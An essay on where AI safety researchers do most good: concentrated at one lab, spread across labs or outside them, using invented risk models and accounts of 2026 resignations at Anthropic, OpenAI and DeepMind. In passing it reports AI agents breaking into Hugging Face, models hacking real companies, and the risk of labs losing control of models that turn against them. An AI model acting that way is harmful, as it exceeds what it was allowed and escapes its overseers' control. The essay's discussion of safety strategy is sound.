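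Neither company has done much to change Ray's mind. He said he would be more impressed with Anthropic if it planned, in some circumstances, to campaign for a worldwide shutdown of 20 years or more. Instead, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped even its own promise to pause. At DeepMind, Alex Turner, whom Xu had named as part of its new safety team in California, resigned in July 2026 over a Google deal with the Pentagon. He said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and that about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal too. A military contract is unusually hard for a researcher to stop, so Turner might have had more success influencing how DeepMind tests its models.

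The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the dangers of concentrating safety researchers in one lab before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He lists groupthink, reluctance to criticise Anthropic, and too much dependence on one organisation that might fail. He takes these dangers seriously but says he is mostly "biting the bullet", because Anthropic was the best place for him to do the particular work he wanted to do. This is a good reason for one person to go there, but if every researcher judges only her own case, most of them could end up at the same company without anyone deciding that they should.

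### Two labs and 100 researchers

Someone replying to Xu said that the answer depends on whether safety is an "O-ring" or a "Swiss-cheese" process. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a single rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In an O-ring process, every precaution has to work, so half a safety team achieves almost nothing. If safety is a Swiss-cheese process, each extra researcher catches some of what the others missed, just as an extra slice of cheese covers some of the holes in a stack.

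Suppose there are two labs and 100 safety researchers (all the numbers in this example are invented). Without any safety staff, each lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. In the Swiss-cheese case, let a lab's chance be

10% × e^(−staff/50),

so that each new researcher removes about 2% of the remaining risk. If all 100 join one lab, its chance falls to 1.35%, while the other lab's stays at 10%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9865 × 0.9, or about 11.2%. With 50 researchers at each lab, both labs have a 3.68% chance and the total is about 7.2%. Spreading out is safer because the first researchers at an unstaffed lab achieve more than the last ones at a crowded lab.

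To put Ray's threshold in numbers, suppose instead that a lab's chance stays at 10% until it has 80 safety researchers and then drops to 1%. Putting everyone in one lab gives a combined chance of 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%. An even split leaves both labs at 10% and gives 19%, the same as if nobody had worked on safety at all.

It also matters which lab is ahead, because perhaps only the leading lab's model will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If lab A has an 80% chance of leading, sending everyone there in the Swiss-cheese case gives a risk of 0.8 × 1.35% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 3.1%, compared with 3.7% for an even split. The best arrangement, with about 85 people at lab A and 15 at lab B, gives 2.9%. Sending all 100 to lab B gives 8.3%. Compared with an even split, gathering in the wrong lab therefore raises the risk much more than gathering in the right one lowers it. Xu's worry about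 Google's computers is, in effect, a worry that Anthropic could be lab B.

Safety researchers may also speed up the lab they join, as the researchers who developed RLHF did. In the example with two equally dangerous labs, each safety researcher might also raise her lab's chance of catastrophe by about 1% of its current level, by improving its products and speeding up its work. The formula would then become 10% × e^(−staff/50) × e^(staff/100), and the combined risk would be 13.3% with everyone in one lab and 11.8% with an even split. If each researcher raised the chance by about 2%, the harm would cancel the benefit, and the combined risk would be 19% however they were divided. If the increase were larger, the world would be safer if they joined neither lab.

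| Assumption | All 100 in one lab | 50 in each lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each researcher removes about 2% of the remaining risk | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Safety staff help only if a lab has at least 80 | 10.9% | 19% |
| As in the first row, but only the leader is dangerous, and the chosen lab has an 80% chance of leading | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| The same, but the chosen lab has a 20% chance of leading | 8.3% | 3.7% |
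| As in the first row, but each researcher also adds about 1% by speeding up the lab | 13.3% | 11.8% |

Nobody has measured how the risk at a real lab changes with the size of its safety team. OpenAI lost about half of its staff working on long-term risks in 2024 and still ranked first for risk assessment two years later, which is weak evidence against the idea that testing collapses once a team falls below some minimum size. But Ray had in mind a threshold for culture, which could exist even if there is none for testing.

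### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a lab much less careful than Anthropic, which talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the danger that its own models will turn against it. Ten of its employees do take that danger seriously. They have little money or political influence, and can only do things that would be less trouble for the company to allow than to prevent by firing them. Shlegeris still thinks they could reduce the risk substantially if they chose their work well. "Ten is much better than zero," he writes, and he would like every major developer to have at least a few such people.

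As a rough illustration, under the Swiss-cheese formula the first ten safety researchers at a lab with none would cut its chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8.2%. Ten more at a lab that already has 90 would cut it from 1.65% to 1.35%, about a sixth as many percentage points.

Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies because they thought their employer was too careless. He says most of them found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises such people to stay if their company has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He says this argument for staying doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would already try to put reasonable precautions in place.

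Two commenters, Zac and Rohin, think Shlegeris is too optimistic about what the ten safety researchers could do. Shlegeris had imagined them getting 3% of the company's computing power, roughly three times their share of a research staff of 1,000. Zac replied that 3% of a frontier lab's computing budget is an enormous sum, and questioned whether a careless lab in a hurry would spend it on a subject it didn't care about. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, guessed 0.3%. He thought useful work was possible even with that, but said almost every useful precaution inconveniences other employees, who would resist it. He thought ten randomly chosen safety researchers would probably not accomplish much, though a well-chosen ten might.

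One defender of the idea conceded that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political skill, which he called atypical among safety researchers. They would have to get things done at a careless lab that doesn't want them done, and a brilliant researcher without those skills might achieve little there. Other commenters pointed out that the company could learn to avoid hiring people who worry about AI, or could confine its most dangerous project to a small group of trusted staff.

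Shlegeris disagrees less than he seems to with those who favour concentration. He expects many more worried people to be outside a careless company than in it, and wants them to do research that the ten people inside can use. He also thinks Anthropic may be a good place to produce such research. So most researchers could work together wherever they are most productive, if every other lab has a few people who know how to apply the results and can persuade their managers to let them.

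### The case for leaving the labs

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, wants safety researchers to leave frontier AI companies. In October he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He grants that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that the United States must win the race against China, as well as each company's claim that only it can be trusted to win.

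Bengio argues partly from his own experience. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because, he now believes, he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He asks readers whether they are doing the same. That is a fair question for anyone with a well-paid and interesting job, but motivated reasoning can also affect people who want to leave. Someone who is miserable at a careless lab has a motive to conclude that she can't change it, because that would justify leaving.

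Bengio's letter is also partly a recruitment advertisement, because researchers could join LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work.

An older essay, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, adds that safety teams help a company look responsible, which makes it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and attract customers. If so, a safety researcher may help a careless lab most when her work has no effect on its models, because the lab gains a reputation for safety without taking precautions. The essay also warns that managers can order her to do research she never signed up for.

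Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism and still took the job. He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and says no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he thinks a person can do good work at a company that does harm overall. He also thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, partly because a frontier lab can do things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence that its models are dangerous. To limit the risk that people would read his move as an endorsement, he published his criticisms before he started, and agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about anything except his own work there.

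Outsiders have the clear advantage that they can work on several labs at once. In the Swiss-cheese example, if 100 independent researchers each did half as much good at each of the two labs as an employee does at one, they would reduce the total risk to 7.2%, the same as an even split. If they did only a quarter as much, the total risk would be 11.8%. With ten labs, they would need to be only a tenth as effective at each lab as an employee to match researchers split evenly among the labs. So the spread of researchers to more labs strengthens the case for independent evaluators, as long as the labs let them in. Evaluators who can see only what the public sees may not be even a tenth as effective as employees.

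### What followed the resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached the largest audience. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he said OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were trying to win the race because they trusted nobody else to.

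Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, according to International Business Times, and took his case to the public. Nine days after he resigned, he appeared on national television in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). In November, at Stanford University, he was still calling for a slowdown in AI development, Grayson reports in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (2026).

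Joe Benton and Josh Engels had already left their jobs for METR by then. Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He called for stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them. He also wrote that merely holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, because the companies were trying to go much faster.

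Engels, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*). He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI (IT之家, 2026, *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了*) and planned to use his time at METR to study why models misbehave and whether existing safeguards are good enough. A second DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, also resigned, warning that AI progress might be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). By Xu's argument, these were serious losses, because he already thought DeepMind had too few safety researchers.

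David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic at the start of October. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Neither Coxon nor Robinson had announced a new employer when these reports appeared.

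*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 169 million views within about five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that the labs' chief executives then added to. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he published his call for a slower pace and promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's models. By the end of the month, six companies had signed the White House accord.

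Much of this had started before Coxon resigned, so he can't be credited with all of it. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July statement on pacing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training to investigate their models' behaviour. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on the day PBS interviewed him.

In an earlier wave of resignations in February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also quit with public warnings, as Barrett (2026) reported on the 16th in *AI safety shake-up*. Eight days after that report, Anthropic's new policy took effect without the promise to pause. So public resignations don't reliably make a company more careful, even when several come at once.

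By September the danger was easier to believe, because models had hacked real companies. Coxon also had support from people still at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Anthropic would have found it much easier to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee if his colleagues had kept quiet, or if they had all left before him.

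Their support also bears on the fear that people at Anthropic will hesitate to criticise it. At least two of them said alarming things in public and kept their jobs. It wasn't a very demanding test, though, since Amodei broadly agreed with Coxon. Criticism of something Anthropic's leaders wanted to defend would be better evidence.

Xu had also worried that after a serious accident, the public might see a lab's former staff as "corrupted", as climate activists might see someone who had tried to clean up an oil company from within. One commenter replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all gone from labs to respected public-interest jobs. The events of 2026 support the commenter, because audiences seem to have trusted Coxon and Benton more for having been insiders.

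There is less evidence that the resignations slowed anyone down. On 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra, and it gave no sign of stopping. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI did cancel the launch of one version of Astra after it failed the company's safety tests, but that was several days before Robinson's essay came out. In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

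The clearest gain was access for evaluators, which Benton and Engels were in a good position to use. They had given up inside information, which Bengio acknowledges is valuable, but a few weeks later Anthropic gave METR much of it. Researchers who leave for a non-profit without access to any lab would give up the same kind of information and gain much less.

### Pressure from staff who stayed

Meanwhile, employees who stayed were also getting results. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff said they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

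OpenAI said instead that its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources close to the companies also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and preferred to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Employees may have pushed for a change that was already under way. Brockman's donation is the best evidence of employees' influence, because researchers had criticised that particular group and the money was his own.

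Researchers have this influence largely because they could leave. The best ones are extremely scarce, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously to keep them. A threat to resign works only if people occasionally carry it out, so Coxon's departure may have strengthened the position of colleagues who stayed, although researchers who resign lose this leverage themselves.

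The same reasoning suggests that safety specialists have less leverage than the people who build the models. A lab may lose months of progress if a star pretraining researcher carries out a threat to join a rival, but managers at a careless lab may welcome the same threat from a safety tester. This is another reason to doubt that Shlegeris's ten would achieve much by themselves, and it suggests that they should spend some of their time making friends with capability researchers.

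Companies also limit what they will accept from employees. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was ordinary security or a warning to others. Either way, employees who share evidence without permission take a serious risk. The July statement was safer to sign, and Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague.

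### Would someone else take the job?

Many lab employees justify staying by saying that someone less conscientious would replace them. Benton heard this from safety researchers, and Marks says companies use a similar argument about less responsible competitors.

Whether a safety researcher should stay at a lab depends on how good her replacement would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she finds ten serious faults a year and her replacement would find eight. By staying she adds only two, so if she could find three as an independent evaluator, she should leave. If nobody would replace her, as might happen at a careless lab, she adds all ten and should probably stay. The easier she is to replace, the weaker her reason for staying. People tend to treat being replaceable as a reason to stay, but it is one only if the replacement would be much worse or would do active harm.

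The argument makes it look less important whether someone who builds the models stays or quits. If she speeds up her lab by 1% and her replacement would speed it up by 0.9%, her resignation slows the lab by about 0.1%. Quitting would therefore do little good in itself, though little would be lost if she left to do something better.

The argument that one resignation changes nothing doesn't apply when many people resign together. A lab can replace one pretraining researcher within months, but it couldn't replace several hundred at once, because too few people have the skills. If most of the employees who signed the July statement resigned in the same week, frontier AI would slow down even if the companies' leaders didn't want it to. Bengio is writing to the whole profession, so the argument doesn't answer him.

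Companies face the same problem on a larger scale, as in the race models. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway. He thinks the solution is for governments and companies to make sure nobody builds it until they know how to do so safely.

Bengio's appeal could lead the wrong people to leave the labs. He is asking those who put safety first to go, and many of these people test models or study how to control them. If they go and the model builders stay, the labs will move just as fast with fewer people checking the results. Coxon's resignation didn't have that drawback, because his job was to make the models more capable.
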